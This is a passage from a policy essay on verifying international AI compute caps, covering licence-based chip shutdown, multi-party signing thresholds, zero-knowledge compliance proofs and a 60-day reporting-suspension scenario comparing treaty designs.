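The strictest design makes chips stop working when reporting stops. Each chip would need a new digital licence, signed by several parties, every few weeks. If a state stopped reporting, the others would refuse to sign, and its chips would shut down or slow down when their licences ran out. Nobody would have to prove a violation or send anyone to switch off a data centre.

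Reactor fuel is a loose precedent. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, but later cut it off because a 1978 American law required inspections at all of a customer's nuclear facilities and India refused them. France took over as supplier in 1982, and India never accepted the inspections. Cutting off a supply works only if the customer can't get it elsewhere, and a country that makes its own chips could make them without the licensing.

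The main objection is that a rival could shut down a large part of a country's economy. The same chips may serve banks, hospitals and the army, and the temptation to disable them would be greatest in a war. Foreign chips already arouse suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

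Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If chips need a licence signed by *k* of *n* licensors to run, any *n* − *k* + 1 licensors can shut them down by refusing to sign. With two licensors who must both sign, either can do this alone. If three of five must sign, a rival would need two others to join it, but a state that had stopped reporting could keep its chips running with its own signature and those of two friendly licensors.

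The licence period is just as hard to set. A 10,000-chip cluster can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a state with a new 30-day licence could complete ten runs of that size before its chips stopped. A three-day licence would leave far less room for cheating, but a three-day network failure could shut down every data centre in the country. The design would also not cover the millions of chips already in use unless governments could add reliable controls to them.

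### Separating proof from secrets

A government that fears spying has less reason to suspend its reports if they reveal almost nothing beyond whether it is complying. Daley calls this property filterability. The compliance claim must be technically separable from other information, because inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see would not be enough. The inspected state must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

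Ideally the proof is zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns that a claim is true and nothing else. *VET Your Agent* (2025) defines a weaker standard for software agents, minimal disclosure, under which a proof must not help the verifier learn a specified secret beyond what the verifier could already work out from the output. Applied to a compute cap, this standard would bar a proof that a run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP from revealing the run's exact size.

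Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He does not think this shows that a whole monitoring system could protect its secrets from a hostile state. If a state could choose a new threshold for each yes-or-no question, ten answers would narrow the possible size of a run to about a thousandth of the original range. The state could also compare the answers with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, which no treaty can filter. Daley therefore wants tests of how much the system leaks under repeated questions before any government relies on it.

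Working examples are still small. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), while Google could not see the test questions. The test produced a result without revealing either side's secrets, but both sides had agreed to it, and neither was a government trying to defeat it.

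Proofs for large training runs are further away. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) says that existing cryptographic systems require a prohibitive amount of extra computation, even for proving a large model's answers. *Zero knowledge verification* (2026), by contrast, estimates that a usable prototype could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for custom chips, and would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training. It also lists thirteen unsolved problems. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to a more basic difficulty. Earlier theoretical work found limits on how efficiently anyone can check computations that consult an outside source, even if privacy is no concern.

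Even perfect proofs would cover only the chips that produced them, so a state with a hidden cluster could still send valid proofs from all its other sites. Such proofs would also do little to prevent a suspension meant as a protest. Russia stopped sending New START notifications mainly because of Ukraine, and notifications that revealed less would probably not have prevented that.

### Sixty days without reports

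Suppose two states, each with 1,000,000 declared H100-equivalents, have agreed to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. After their warships collide and sailors die, one state stops reporting on its AI chips for 60 days but says it will keep to the cap. The table compares a treaty that links the cap to reporting with one that expressly separates them.

| Day | Linkage, with a 30-day trigger | Severability, with a protected minimum |
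|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports stop, and the cap binds both | Reports stop, but sealed records and notices of large runs continue |
| 30 | The cap lapses for both | The other state withholds its own reports, and the cap binds both |
| 59 | Either could have lawfully finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips | Any run above the cap is still a violation |
| 60 | Reports resume, but there is no cap to check | Reports resume, and inspectors start opening the records |

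Under linkage, a collision at sea has ended the cap even though neither side cheated. The two governments could agree to restore it on day 60, but any model trained in the meantime would still exist, and whichever side had trained one would have an advantage to protect. Both sides would also have had reason to start preparing for day 30 as soon as the reports stopped.

Severability keeps the cap in force while reporting is suspended, but the other state has to accept more risk. A dishonest government could use 1 per cent of its declared chips to complete about twenty forbidden runs in the 60 days. It would have to falsify its sealed records as it went, and inspectors might catch it afterwards, though they would need to do much of the checking in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding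 audits, which look for active deception, are not yet feasible.

The strongest argument for linkage is that it might prevent the suspension. A government that values the cap will hesitate to stop reporting if doing so would also end the cap. Suppose the chance of a suspension in a given period is 20 per cent under severability and 10 per cent under linkage, and that one suspending government in ten would cheat. Severability then leads to a secret violation in 2 per cent of periods, while linkage ends the cap in 10 per cent. On these invented figures, linkage is better only if a secret violation does more than five times as much harm as losing the cap.

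Letting the cap lapse when reporting stops makes sense if a government mainly fears falling behind, because a secret violation could be far worse for it than an open race, in which it can at least compete. Letting the cap lapse makes little sense if the government fears that a model above the cap could be catastrophic whoever trains it, because everyone would then be allowed to train such models in response to one possible violation. Supporters of an AI treaty, such as Scher and colleagues, fear that kind of catastrophe, so they should prefer a cap that stays in force when reporting stops.

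The 60-day case favors severability because reporting resumes. If it didn't, the sealed records would stay unopened and the other state's doubts would keep growing. A severable treaty would therefore need a deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which the automatic responses became harsher, and a later one after which the other state could withdraw. The cap would still ultimately depend on reporting, but a short dispute over another issue would no longer be enough to end it.
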